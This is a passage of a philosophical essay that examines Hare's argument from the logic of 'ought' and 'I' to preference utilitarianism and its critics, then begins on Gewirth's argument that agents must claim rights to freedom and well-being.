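Hare claimed that if someone knows that sentence 2 is true, and knows what being in that situation would be like, then sentence 1 is also true of them. He considered this a conceptual truth. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named it conditional reflection. *Prescriptions and Universalizability* (Elstein, 2013), a defence of Hare, writes it as a step from *p* > pref(*x*) to pref(*p* > *x*), where *p* is being in the situation, > means "if … then" and pref means "I prefer that".

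For example, a hotel owner who loves loud music wants it on tonight, but she knows that if she were the guest in room twelve, who is trying to sleep, she would badly want it off. According to Hare, if she really knows what that would be like, she now prefers, as strongly as she would as the guest, that the music be turned off if she is ever in exactly that guest's position. This does not conflict with her wanting the music on tonight, because the two preferences are about different situations. They conflict only when she tries to say what *ought* to happen, because she then has to prescribe the same thing for both situations.

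People easily confuse knowing that someone is suffering, imagining the suffering, and preferring not to suffer in that person's place. An interrogator may know from his prisoner's screams that the man is in agony. Hare thought that moral thinking also requires the interrogator to represent to himself what the agony is like. He learns this mostly by analogy, because the prisoner's body and circumstances resemble his own. Hare regarded imagination as a common source of error, so he gave it only the role of making vivid what the interrogator already knows.

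If the interrogator does represent the agony accurately, conditional reflection implies that he prefers that nobody inflict it on him if he is ever in the prisoner's place. It does not imply that he pities the prisoner. He may still want the agony to continue, and he has a problem only if he thinks it ought to continue.

Elstein explains how Hare arrived at this claim. Hare began with the close connection between suffering and wanting it to stop. He then argued that someone who believes he would suffer in a certain situation must now want the suffering to end if he is ever in that situation. Finally, he extended this from suffering to all preferences. The first two steps are plausible, because it is hard to see how someone could grasp what severe pain is like and be indifferent to undergoing it. Most of the counterexamples concern the third step.

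### Why Hare thought "I" is prescriptive

Conditional reflection seems to violate Hume's Law, which Hare accepted. It is a fact that Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if knowing this fact commits someone to the prescription "let me win if I am Napoleon", Hare risks deriving a kind of imperative from a statement of fact.

Hare answered that "if I were Napoleon, I would want to win" is not purely factual, because "I" is partly prescriptive. A man who thinks of the person going to the dentist tomorrow as himself already wants that person not to suffer. In general, Hare thought that anyone who recognises that a person in some situation would be himself already prescribes that the person's preferences be satisfied, other things being equal.

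C. C. W. Taylor objected in 1965 that nobody can imagine being Napoleon, because nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon. Hare replied that a name such as "Smith" implies some of Smith's properties, whereas "I" implies none, except perhaps being a person. He doubted even that exception, since people would understand a notice on a stove that read "I am hot". He was willing to consider situations in which he was a stove, a mountain or a tree, though he thought this pointless because he could not care what happened to him if he became one.

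Hare's dentist example is persuasive because nearly everyone cares about their own pain tomorrow. But a reckless young man who says "I shall be in pain when I'm seventy, and I couldn't care less" is using "I" correctly, and his friends know whom he means even though they may think him foolish.

Rønnow-Rasmussen's main objection comes from Hare's own earlier account of prescribing. Critics had pointed out that people often use moral words without prescribing anything. Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, a Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* (2007), gives the example "If he ought to reveal his sources, then he will do so." Someone who says this has not told anybody to reveal anything. Hare had agreed that a speaker does not prescribe in an if-clause, but he thought that "ought" keeps its meaning there because the prescription is "in the offing". For example, anyone who adds "he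 ought to reveal his sources" does prescribe, and can then conclude that he will reveal them.

But the sentence "If I were in that situation, I would prefer …" is also conditional. On Hare's own account, someone who merely considers it is not prescribing, even if "I" is a prescriptive word. So the meaning of "I" cannot explain why understanding the sentence would give anyone a preference.

Rønnow-Rasmussen adds an objection he takes from Ingmar Persson. Even if "I" has a prescriptive part, people could drop it and use a purely descriptive "I". Hare himself argued that speakers can always turn an evaluative word into a descriptive one. The hotel owner could then know everything about being the guest in room twelve without having any preference about what should happen if she were that guest.

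Sobel likewise denies that Hare's premises are analytic, or true by virtue of the meanings of "ought" and of "I" as people use it in deliberation. He describes Hare's test for such truths. If one statement entails another, a listener who understands both will be baffled by someone who asserts the first and denies the second, as he would be if told that a disc was both rotating and standing still. Conditional reflection does badly on this test, because "If I became a heroin addict I would want heroin, and I hope that nobody would give me any" is an ordinary thing to say.

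### Understanding a preference and rejecting it

The heroin case is one of several counterexamples Elstein discusses. In another, someone knows he would want to eat a lot of crisps if he falsely believed they were healthy, but he does not now want anyone to feed him crisps if he ever makes that mistake.

Elstein replies by restricting the principle. Thinking of someone as "I" means adopting that person's interests, and people's preferences are usually a good guide to their interests. When they aren't, one should correct for the error. Suppose a man knows that in some situation he would like strawberry ice cream better than chocolate, but would ask for the chocolate tub because he had mixed up the two. He now prefers that he be given the strawberry in that situation. Elstein notes that Hare included a similar restriction in articles of 1976 and 1979 but left it out of *Moral Thinking*.

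The restriction works well where the preference depends on a factual mistake. It is harder to apply to a willing heroin addict who understands the drug's effects and wants it anyway. Elstein would say that the addict is irrational, but if he has all the facts and his preferences are consistent, calling him irrational looks like a judgement about what is good for people. In that case, deciding which preferences to reflect requires values as well as logic and facts.

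Hare could also reply that people do form a preference for heroin in the imagined case, but that other preferences outweigh it. He says only that one prescribes satisfying the other person's preferences *other things being equal*. This reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that the acquired preference is as strong as the original. A doctor who was once addicted and remembers the craving vividly might tell her husband never to give her the drug if she relapses, however much she begs. She knows what the craving is like, but it seems very unlikely that she now has an equally strong wish for someone to satisfy it.

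Daskal raises a related problem by separating preferences from prescriptions. Hare thought prescriptions express preferences, so he applied conditional reflection to both. Daskal thinks a person can keep a critical distance from what they would prescribe in someone else's place. He is unsure whether the same is true of preferences, so he does not flatly reject conditional reflection for them.

A woman may have grown up believing that girls should leave school early to look after their brothers. Someone who understands her completely may see that he would prescribe the same thing in her place. This gives him no reason to prescribe it now, even for the case in which he is her. According to Daskal, he must instead reflect what he thinks she would prescribe if she were well informed about values, which can give her interests more weight than she gives them herself. Daskal argues that this restricted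 principle still imposes important constraints on moral judgements, but that it does not establish utilitarianism on its own. The principle also depends on a prior view of which values are sound, so two people with different values could both follow it and still disagree about what she should do.

The man who wanted to go to prison if he became a bad debtor is a harder case, because he would disregard even a preference that involves no mistake. *Richard M. Hare* (Baron, 2023) describes someone who thinks that heretics should burn and accepts that he should burn too if he is one. He could grasp how much he would hate burning and still disregard that preference. Hare's answer was that such a person has not imagined the burning vividly enough.

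This may often be true, since few people have much idea of what it is like to burn. But Hare needs some way to tell whether the man has imagined it well enough. If the only evidence for this is that the man now prefers not to burn, Hare has made his claim true by definition, and nobody can use it to show a real fanatic that he is mistaken. If there is other evidence, such as how accurately the man can describe what a burning heretic feels, some fanatics might pass the test and still favor the burning.

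### Weakness of will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one problem with Hare's analysis of "ought" as everyone's first objection to prescriptivism. People often say that they ought to do something, mean it, and don't do it. A driver who has injured a cyclist and fled may lie awake thinking that he ought to go to the police, and still not have gone a month later. On Hare's analysis, "I ought to go" entails the command "let me go", and people who sincerely accept a command obey it when they can. It follows that if the driver could have gone, he does not really believe that he ought to go.

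Hare gave several answers over forty years. In 1952 he said that such a person may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" in a sense that has lost its full prescriptive meaning. He returned to the problem in *Freedom and Reason*, and in a 1992 encyclopedia article he acknowledged that different things go wrong in different cases, and that Plato's picture of a soul divided into parts may sometimes be close to the truth. He also took comfort in knowing that Socrates and Aristotle had faced much the same objection.

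Each of these answers fits some people. An agoraphobic who thinks she ought to go to her brother's funeral may be unable to leave the house. A teenager who says he ought to write a thank-you letter may mean only that his parents expect one. But the driver knows where the police station is and could walk there, and his sleepless nights suggest he is not just reporting what other people think.

Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, pressed the objection further with the example of shamelessness. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains, she thought that a shameless person can make a full moral judgement without endorsing the norms behind it. Hare replied that such a person is most probably rejecting conventional morality. That may well describe a man who boasts of his affairs because he thinks marriage is a sham, but not one who says that he is treating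 his wife badly, has no excuse, and will keep seeing his mistress.

The objection also affects the creditor argument. B gave up the judgement that he ought to jail A because he could not accept "let C put me into prison". But he could say instead that C ought to put him into prison, and that he dreads it and will do everything he can to avoid it. If the driver can sincerely think that he ought to go to the police while trying to avoid them, B's dread of prison does not show that he rejects the judgement that C ought to jail him. So Hare has to deny that the driver is sincere, or else find another way to answer B. Plato's idea of a divided soul does not help Hare, because part of B could then prescribe prison for all debtors while another part wanted to escape it.

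Hare could instead claim a weaker link between "ought" and action. Gensler's theorem still holds if acting against one's moral beliefs is merely objectionable, and B could likewise be criticized for not wanting what he says ought to happen. But this criticism assumes that people ought to live by their moral judgements, which Hare had hoped to derive from the meaning of "ought" alone.

Elstein sees a similar weakness in Hare's derivation of universalizability from the meaning of moral words. Someone who dislikes the conclusions that moral words commit them to can use slightly different words that do not require universalizability, which Elstein calls "shmoralising". He therefore replaces this part of Hare's theory with a Kantian argument that universalizability is a condition of being an agent. People cannot avoid this condition by changing their vocabulary, because they cannot stop being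 agents.

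## Hare's step from universal prescriptions to utilitarianism

By this stage of Hare's argument, a person who fully understands how an act affects others has acquired, for each of their preferences, a matching preference about what should happen if he were in their place. Hare thought that when this person looks for a moral judgement he can accept, he will choose the act that satisfies the greatest total of preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more.

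### The bicycle and the car

In *Moral Thinking*, a driver can park his car only by moving somebody else's bicycle, and the bicycle's owner would mildly prefer that he leave it alone. Suppose that the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of 5, and the owner's preference against has a strength of 2. (Hare largely takes for granted that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, which many economists and philosophers doubt.) The driver then reasons as follows:

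1. As things are, I prefer with strength 5 that the bicycle move.
2. If I were the owner, I would prefer with strength 2 that it stay. So I now prefer, with strength 2, that it stay in the case where I am the owner. (By conditional reflection.)
3. If I say that I ought to move it, I prescribe moving it in both cases. If I say that I ought not to, I prescribe leaving it in both. (By universalizability.)
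4. Moving it in both cases satisfies the preference of strength 5 and frustrates the one of strength 2. Leaving it does the reverse. So I prescribe moving it.

Hare compares this to a man whose bicycle is in the way of his own car. Moving the bicycle is a nuisance, but having nowhere to park is a bigger one, so he moves it. Hare thought the driver in the original case had likewise turned a conflict between two people into a conflict between two of his own preferences, which he could settle by acting on the stronger one.

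The owner would reach the same verdict, because she would be weighing the same preferences, 5 against 2. If she needed the bicycle exactly where it was, and her preference had a strength of 7, both would conclude that the driver ought to leave it.

Now suppose that the only place to put the bicycle is in front of a florist's door. The driver's preference for moving it is +4, the owner's is −3 and the florist's is −2. The total is −1, so the driver ought to leave the bicycle where it is, even though his preference is the strongest. This reasoning generalizes to preference utilitarianism for a choice between doing an act and not doing it. If the affected people's preferences for the act are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with negative values for those against it, the agent ought to do it if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ is greater than zero.

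### Why the preferences need not conflict

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, explains a gap in Hare's argument that G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson had noticed in the 1980s. He calls it the No-Conflict Problem and illustrates it with a professor who would like to cycle to work on a sunny day while two students wait for him, using the numbers +4, −3 and −2.

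When a man's own bicycle blocks his own car, his two preferences are about the same situation, and he can't satisfy both. But the driver's three preferences are about three different situations. He wants the bicycle moved as things are, left alone if he were its owner, and left alone if he were the florist. Moving it satisfies the first preference and frustrates neither of the others, because he isn't the owner or the florist, so he has no conflicting preferences to weigh.

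Universalizability brings back some conflict, since the driver has to prescribe the same thing for all three situations. Hare's own method was to extend one preference to the other situations and see whether it outweighs the opposing preferences there. This works for two people. The driver extends his preference of strength 5 to the situation in which he is the owner, where it outweighs the opposing preference of strength 2. Elstein argues that Schueler missed this step, and that Hare did compare preferences about a single situation.

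The method goes wrong with three people. The driver's preference of +4 outweighs the −3 in the owner's situation and the −2 in the florist's. He can therefore prescribe moving the bicycle in every situation, although the total is −1. No situation contains both the owner's and the florist's objections, so he never weighs his preference against the two combined.

Persson suggested that the driver could pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat the three possibilities as equally likely. Moving the bicycle would then have an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he would leave it. But Hare wanted moral thinking to use all the facts, and the driver knows who he is. If he reaches a conclusion only by pretending otherwise, it isn't clear why he should accept it once he stops pretending.

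### The smallest change of mind

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair in 1996. They write the driver's preferences about the three situations as a list, (+4, −3, −2). A moral judgement requires a uniform list, (x, x, x). They suggest that the driver should make his preferences uniform while changing them as little as possible, just as a person who learns that one of her beliefs is false should keep as many of the others as she can.

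To find the smallest change, they treat each list as a point in space and measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points. The square of that distance is:

(x − 4)² + (x + 3)² + (x + 2)² = 3x² + 2x + 29

This is smallest when x = −1/3, the average of the three original preferences. The same holds for any number of people, so the nearest uniform preference favours an act exactly when the average, and therefore the total, is above zero. The result also extends to choices among more than two acts.

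The calculation is correct, but it gives the utilitarian answer only because of the way it measures distance. One could instead add up the sizes of the changes, or use only the largest one. All three measures are impartial, since none favours the driver's actual position over the others. The table shows what each measure implies for the original case and for one where the driver cares more and the other two care less.

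| How to measure the change | Resulting value of x | Driver +4, others −3 and −2 | Driver +6, others −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | The average | −1/3: leave it | +4/3: move it |
| Sum of the separate changes | The middle value | −2: leave it | −1: leave it |
| Largest single change | Halfway between the two extremes | +1/2: move it | +5/2: move it |

Adding up the separate changes turns the outcome into a majority vote, so the strength of the driver's preference doesn't matter. Using the largest change protects whoever would otherwise have to give up most. Only the straight-line measure gives the utilitarian answer in every case, so anyone who doesn't already accept utilitarianism needs a reason to prefer it. Rabinowicz admits that he has none, and he is puzzled that this measure gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness that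 utilitarians don't share. Elstein replies that people do give especially strong preferences proportionate weight when their own desires conflict, and that the straight-line measure extends this habit to other people. That explains the measure's appeal, but the habit may not suit conflicts between different people, who don't share the benefits.

Rabinowicz also doubts the analogy between preferences and beliefs. Someone who gives up a belief gives up something they take to be true, so they have a reason to give up as few beliefs as possible. They have no similar reason to keep a preference, except perhaps that preferences are hard to change.

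### Universalizing each preference separately

Elstein suggested another repair, which Rabinowicz came to think was closer to Hare and begged fewer questions. On this proposal, the driver universalizes each of his three preferences before he weighs them. His wish to park then counts in favour of moving the bicycle in all three situations, and the wishes he acquired from the owner and the florist count against moving it in all three. In each situation, he now has conflicting preferences of +4, −3 and −2, and weighing them in the ordinary way gives −1.

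Philosophers call considerations like these pro tanto, meaning that they count for something even when others outweigh them. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch still counts for something when a child has to go to hospital.

Rabinowicz's remaining worry is about the first move. Universalizability applies to moral judgements, and the driver's wish to park is not yet one, so why must he universalize it? Elstein answers that when the driver lets a preference count towards a moral verdict, he treats it as a moral reason, and a reason in one situation must be a reason in every situation like it. This is a good answer for a driver who already lets every preference count. But a driver could instead look for a universal prescription by asking, for example, who was there first. He would then ignore the strength of all three preferences and be just as consistent.

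### Vendler's proposal

Zeno Vendler, a philosopher of language, thought there was no gap. When I imagine being Fidel Castro, with his body, memories and desires, I imagine the actual world from his point of view. Nothing of me remains in what I imagine that would make it a different situation. If Vendler is right, the driver's three preferences are all about the same situation, so they do conflict and he can weigh them.

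Rabinowicz replies that this solves one problem but creates a worse one. Conditional reflection was plausible because people care about themselves, including what would happen to them in circumstances they may never face. If imagining the florist's position is only a change of viewpoint, the driver isn't imagining anything that could happen to *him*, and his concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt her preferences. So either the situations are different and the preferences don't conflict, or the situation is the same and he never acquires her preferences. Coetzee (1992) similarly argues in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* that the desires Hare tells the driver to regard as his own are not properly his.

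Elstein thinks that Hare can accept Vendler's account, because self-concern attaches to points of view as well as to possible worlds. A patient with amnesia might read the notes on everyone in his ward and still badly want to know which bed is his, although the answer would add nothing to the description of the ward. This shows that a person can have preferences about which point of view is his, but not that a driver who knows he is not the florist must care about her point of view.

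### Mackie's three stages

Even if one of these repairs works, it relies on more than the logic of "ought". J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that Hare had run together three things that people might mean by universalizing a judgement. As Elstein reports them, they are:

1. ignoring the bare difference between one individual and another;
2. imagining oneself in other people's circumstances, to avoid favouring oneself;
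3. imagining oneself with their preferences too, to avoid favouring one's own tastes and ideals.

For example, a teetotaller who wants to close every pub satisfies the first requirement if he would also close a pub he owned. To satisfy the second, he has to imagine being a regular whose pub has closed, but since he imagines this with his own dislike of drink, he may think it no loss. Only the third requires him to imagine wanting the beer. Mackie thought that utilitarianism depends on the third requirement, but that only the first could plausibly be part of what moral words mean.

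Hare's 1981 argument is partly an answer to this. Hare derives only the first requirement from the meaning of "ought", and derives the third from conditional reflection, which he thought followed from the meaning of "I". Coetzee regards this as a departure from Hare's earlier claim that the logic of the moral words was enough. Singer (1990), in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, agreed with Mackie that the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to be a utilitarian, but thought that Hare could fill the gap with some of Mackie's own arguments.

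### Other theories that fit the premises

In *Hare's Error*, Gale accepts Hare's account of moral language but denies that utilitarianism follows from it. Hare held that universalizability gives everyone's equal preferences equal weight, because a universal principle cannot single out individuals. But he also wrote that moral judgements are universalizable only in the sense that they entail identical judgements about identical cases. The principle "count the worst-off person's preferences double" meets that condition. Suppose the driver's preference for moving the bicycle has strength 5, and its much poorer owner's preference for leaving it has strength 3. Doubling hers to 6 means he should leave the bicycle, and she should do the same if they changed places. Gale's own example is maximin, the principle, associated with John Rawls, of giving priority to the worst off. She notes that M. H.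 Lessnoff had argued in 1978 that Hare's premises lead to something like maximin, and that Bernard Williams thought no normative theory could follow from the logic of moral words alone.

Gale is right about universalizability, but her criticism largely leaves out conditional reflection. If the driver really acquires a preference as strong as the owner's, Hare can say that the two preferences get equal weight because they are equally strong. He still has to explain why the driver should combine his preferences by adding them up. People don't always do this with their own preferences. A cautious man may turn down a gamble with a good average result because he can't bear the worst outcome, and if he thinks about the three positions in the same way, he will choose whatever is least bad for the person who does worst.

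In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of *Moral Thinking*, Munzer (1984) objects to an earlier step. Hare first proposes that an act's effects on people's preferences may be what matters about it, and a few pages later he treats them as what does matter. Munzer gives the example of a religious believer who thinks that what matters about an act is whether God can accept it. She can apply this standard to everyone, including herself, without misusing the word "ought". Munzer argues that if utilitarianism is a substantive moral doctrine and Hume's Law is correct, Hare must have relied on a moral premise somewhere, and that it is probably the claim that effects on preferences are what matter. Hare himself had written in 1963 that there is "absolutely no content for a moral prescription that is ruled out by logic" (quoted in Gorr 1985, *Reason, Impartiality and Utilitarianism*).

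The philosopher T. M. Scanlon likewise asked why preferences should be the only input. Elstein replies that everyone must admit that their own preferences matter, and that anyone who wants to add something else must argue for it. This is a reasonable way to allocate the burden of proof, but it does not show that Munzer's believer is inconsistent.

The economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, derives a weighted sum of utilities from explicit premises. It assumes that each person's preferences among risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the moral ranking of those prospects obeys the same axioms, and that the moral ranking ranks two prospects equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. It follows that some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the moral ranking. Making the weights equal requires a further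 premise of impartiality and some way of comparing one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi, like Hare, based such comparisons on imagining oneself in other people's positions, an approach that *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* finds problematic. A critic of the theorem can say exactly which premise she rejects. If she thinks it better to toss a coin for a single dose of medicine than simply to give it to one of two equally sick patients, she rejects the axioms for the moral ranking. Hare's argument has no stated premise that plays the role of those axioms. Daskal thinks that Harsanyi does not quite reach traditional utilitarianism either, though he gets relatively close.

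### The fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare conceded that his argument could not move a fanatic who puts an ideal above his own interests. The argument fails against a Nazi who would want people to kill him if he turned out to be Jewish, for example, because his prescription is universal. Hare took comfort in how extremely rare such people are, but Gale points out that their rarity doesn't matter for the logic. If the Nazi can universalize his prescription while giving his victims' wishes hardly any weight, then universalizability doesn't require giving everyone's wishes equal weight.

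By 1981 Hare had come to treat an ideal as one more preference. It differs from a taste for coffee in being about how everyone should live, but its moral weight likewise depends on how strong it is and how many people share it. A Nazi who thinks clearly will acquire his victims' preferences for staying alive, and his own preference for their deaths is most unlikely to be stronger than all of those together. If he insisted on it anyway, he would be favouring an ideal because it was his, which is a kind of egoism. If his preference were the stronger, the killing would be right on utilitarian grounds, and he would have no disagreement with Hare. According to Munzer, Hare therefore held that a fanatic who thinks critically and still rejects utilitarian conclusions is impossible even in theory.

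This answer begs the question against the fanatic. The Nazi thinks that Jews should die because his ideal is correct, regardless of how strongly he or anyone else feels about it. Hare can call that egoism only if he has already shown that ideals count in proportion to the strength of people's attachment to them, and a fanatic who denies this rejects utilitarianism without contradicting himself. People with admirable ideals could make the same complaint. A campaigner against slavery doesn't think that her cause would be weaker if slaveholders cared more about keeping their slaves.

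The 1981 answer also makes the verdict depend on how many people want something. If a thousand people each want one man dead with a strength of 1, and he wants to live with a strength of 900, the total favours killing him. Hare thought that such cases would not arise in practice. Elstein would exclude what Ronald Dworkin called external preferences, meaning preferences about other people's lives. He argues that conditional reflection doesn't apply to them, because I can understand what it is to care passionately about the survival of Venice without now wanting it to survive in the case where I care about it. On this view, each of the thousand would have only his own wish to weigh against the victim's life.

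But each of them would still have that wish. Hare saw this in 1988, when he discussed a man who wants homosexuals in prison so much that he would accept prison himself if he were one. If other people need not take on this man's preference, he may reach a different moral conclusion from theirs, and Hare said that "we cannot argue with him". Elstein tries to solve this problem by asking how the man can think his preference morally relevant when he knows that everyone else is justified in ignoring it. The question is much less awkward for a man who believes that the others are mistaken than for one who regards his hatred as a mere preference.

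### Two levels of moral thinking

Critics also attacked Hare's conclusion directly. If a sheriff can prevent a mob from lynching several people only by executing one innocent suspect, utilitarianism seems to require him to do it. Hare answered by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as "don't kill" and "keep your promises". At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to teach and what to do when two of them conflict.

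Hare thought that people are too ignorant and too good at deceiving themselves to calculate consequences every time. A rule that permits adultery when a marriage is already ending might have better results than a flat prohibition if everybody applied it honestly. But would-be adulterers are quick to decide that a marriage is ending, so it may be better for people to accept the flat prohibition. Similarly, a utilitarian can want sheriffs who would never consider executing an innocent man. Hare concluded that our horror at such an execution is no evidence against utilitarianism, since utilitarians have good reason to encourage that horror.

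Williams and Mackie doubted that one person could think at both levels. A woman who believes her principle against lying is only a device for satisfying preferences will find it hard to hold on to when a lie looks useful. Hare compared her to a military commander, who can keep both his tactics and the aim of winning in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this comparison fits rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop helping. Hare wanted moral principles to have a stronger hold, so that people feel compunction about breaking them even when breaking them is right.

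The distinction also leaves unwelcome preferences in place at the critical level, where a sadist's wish to torture counts as much as an equally strong wish to help the poor. Hare discussed Roman crowds who loved watching gladiators die, and replied that chariot races or football would have entertained them just as well. Munzer doubts this because, for all anyone knows, football would have thrilled those Romans about as much as lawn bowling thrills most people today. He is more confident that such a preference deserves little or no weight than in any calculation about Roman entertainment. Hare would call that an appeal to intuition, which he excluded from critical thinking, but he could exclude it only if the derivation of utilitarianism was already secure.

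### Singer's change of view

Southan (2017) observes in *Peter Singer, R.M. Hare, and the Trouble With Logical Consistency* that philosophers now largely reject Hare's account of moral judgement, but that it survives among animal advocates and effective altruists through Peter Singer's frequent appeals to consistency.

Singer has since given up that foundation. Singer (2025) explains that he once held Hare's universal prescriptivism and, like Hare, derived preference utilitarianism from it. While writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he came to accept that ethics is objective and that the most defensible utilitarianism is hedonistic, which judges acts by the pleasure and suffering they cause. Hare may also have moved some way towards hedonistic utilitarianism. Elstein reports that in 1999 Hare seemed to accept Mane Hajdin's argument that Hare's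 theory leads to this view once external preferences are excluded. But Hare would still have derived it from the logic of "ought" and "I", whereas Singer now relies on objective truths about ethics, which a person could deny without misusing either word.

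## Gewirth's step from acting to claiming a right

Hare's argument applies only to people who make moral judgements. Gewirth starts from acting for purposes, which amoralists also do. In *Reason and Morality* he argues first that every agent must claim rights to freedom and well-being, and then that the agent must grant the same rights to everybody else. Many critics think the argument fails in the first step.

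Suppose Ruth is building a boat because she wants to sail to Norway. Her neighbour Owen is thinking of locking her in her house to stop her. Ruth plans and reasons well, but she is an amoralist. Gewirth has to show that she must still claim a right that Owen not lock her in.

### The dialectical method

Every line of Gewirth's argument is a judgement that Ruth must accept from her own standpoint as an agent. The Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Gewirth, Alan* (1992) explains that the method is "dialectical" because it proceeds from the agent's own beliefs and claims, and "necessary" because those claims come with acting. A judgement is dialectically necessary for Ruth if she cannot deny it without contradicting the fact that she is an agent. An argument based on her church membership would also start from things she accepts, but she could escape it by leaving the church.

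The method restricts Gewirth and his critics alike. Deryck Beyleveld, a legal philosopher who has defended the argument since the 1980s, says in *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013) that nobody may support or block a step with a consideration that is not itself dialectically necessary. Gewirth therefore cannot assume that Ruth cares about Owen, and a critic cannot object that she happens to be selfish. White (2020) adds in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* that readers who follow such an argument in their own case should ask of each claim whether they must accept it here and now. White considers it evasion to reject a claim only because of where it seems to be leading.

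Christoph Bambauer explains in a chapter of *Rights-Based Ethics* (2026), a collection Düwell edited with two colleagues, why Gewirth starts with action. Moral demands of any kind would be pointless without agents to receive them, so a theory that starts from action does not favour one morality over another.

Gewirth says that an agent who rejects the argument contradicts herself. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, describes the mistake a little differently. If Ruth denies a dialectically necessary claim, she misunderstands what it is to be an agent and so implies that she is not one. But she also presupposes that she is one, because only an agent can make claims about what she may or ought to do.

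### From a purpose to necessary goods

In Ruth's voice, the first half of the argument runs as follows:

1. I am building a boat in order to sail to Norway.
2. Sailing to Norway is good.
3. Because I need freedom and well-being for any purpose at all, they are necessary goods for me.
4. So I must have them.
5. Other people ought, at the very least, not to interfere with them.
6. I have rights to freedom and well-being.

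In a summary that Toddington quotes, Gewirth divides the argument into stages. Ruth first makes evaluative judgements, about what is good, and then, around line 4, makes a deontic one, about what people must or may do.

Line 1 contains the two features that Gewirth finds in every action, voluntariness and purposiveness. Voluntariness means Ruth controls what she does by her own unforced choice, knowing the relevant circumstances. Purposiveness means she does it for the sake of some goal. If Owen pushed her and she fell against the hull, her fall would have neither feature, so it would not be an action.

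"Good" in line 2 means only "worth achieving" by whatever standard Ruth uses. She may want to impress her sister. She may even suspect that the trip is foolish, as long as she values it enough to keep building.

Line 3 brings in what she needs for this or any other purpose. Freedom, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is the actual ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice. Owen would take it away if he locked Ruth in or deceived her about what she was doing, and an addiction could take it away without his help. Well-being has three levels:

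- Basic well-being includes life, health, physical integrity and mental equilibrium, along with the food, clothing and shelter that maintain them. Ruth cannot build anything if she is starving.
- Nonsubtractive well-being is whatever she needs to keep her present capacity for action from shrinking. She loses some of it if a thief takes her tools, a timber merchant breaks his promise to deliver, or someone slanders her to the bank.
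- Additive well-being is whatever expands her capacity, such as education, income, self-esteem and courage. A course in navigation would add to it.

Donald Regan objects that an agent doesn't have to value a freedom nearly as broad as Gewirth supposes. Ruth has to be free to shape planks and leave the harbour, but she may not care whether she is free to publish pamphlets. Gewirth needs the broader freedom because his argument requires all agents to claim the same goods. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that a prudent agent must identify with the role of an agent in general, and so has reason to claim what agents in general need. This is sensible advice for Ruth, who will want other things after Norway but doesn't yet know what. But it assumes that she cares now about purposes she doesn't have yet. She would still be an agent, though an imprudent one,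 if she cared about nothing beyond this voyage.

### What kind of "must"?

In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld reports that some critics, including Kai Nielsen, accuse Gewirth of confusing a non-normative "must" with an "ought". "A boat must displace its own weight in water to float" is a fact about boats, and someone who hates sailing can agree with it. If "I must have freedom" is the same sort of statement, nothing follows from it about what anybody ought to do.

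Gewirth answers that Ruth is trying to get to Norway. When she says that she must have her freedom, she is therefore advocating that she have it, rather than making a detached report about how means connect to ends.

Beyleveld supports this with a principle about means. If Ruth needs something for a purpose, she ought to act to secure it or give up the purpose, the same two options that Gensler's ends-means rule allows. Beyleveld argues that she cannot reject this principle and still understand herself as trying to achieve something by what she does. Since she needs freedom and well-being whatever her purpose is, she cannot escape the requirement by choosing a different purpose. So she ought to defend her freedom and well-being unless she is willing to accept general damage to her ability to act. Beyleveld includes this exception because he does not assume that agents want to go on being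 agents, since a person's purpose may be to end her own life.

This seems to me a good answer to Nielsen's charge as far as Ruth's own conduct goes.

 It gives her a real "ought", but one addressed only to herself, and line 5 is about what Owen ought to do.

### Prudential claims on other people

An "ought" is prudential if it rests on someone's own interests or purposes, as in "Ruth ought to buy a better saw". Gewirth thinks that Ruth's right is prudential in this sense. It is a claim right, meaning that it places a duty on others, but only her own need justifies it. He cannot yet call it a moral right, because he defines a moral claim as one that upholds other people's interests as well as the speaker's, and Ruth has not accepted any such claim.

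The philosopher Martin Golding said he did not understand what a prudential right could be. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, found this surprising. Legal rights rest on law rather than morality, so he saw no reason why other rights should not rest on prudence. He added that Marx had attacked the rights of man as the rights of "egoistic man", so the idea of a self-interested right was not new.

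Ruth ought to buy a saw because it serves her own purpose, whereas Owen's supposed duty not to lock the door serves Ruth's purpose rather than his. *Williams' False Dilemma* states that the other person ought to refrain from interfering so that the *agent* can achieve her purposes, and that it does not follow that he ought to refrain for the sake of his own. Owen can understand this kind of "ought" and still wonder why he should act on it.

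Golding made a similar point with the example of a customer who tells a waiter that he wants a cup of coffee. The waiter has a reason to bring it because both accept the rules of a restaurant. Gewirth replied by distinguishing prescribing *for* people, which suggests that they accept the speaker's authority or rules, from prescribing *to* them, which does not. Ruth can address her claim to Owen while expecting him to ignore it. She assumes only that he can reason and has purposes of his own, and so can understand and respect the claim. But the same is true of a bare demand, and a demand does not create a duty just because the other person understands it.

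### Rights and social rules

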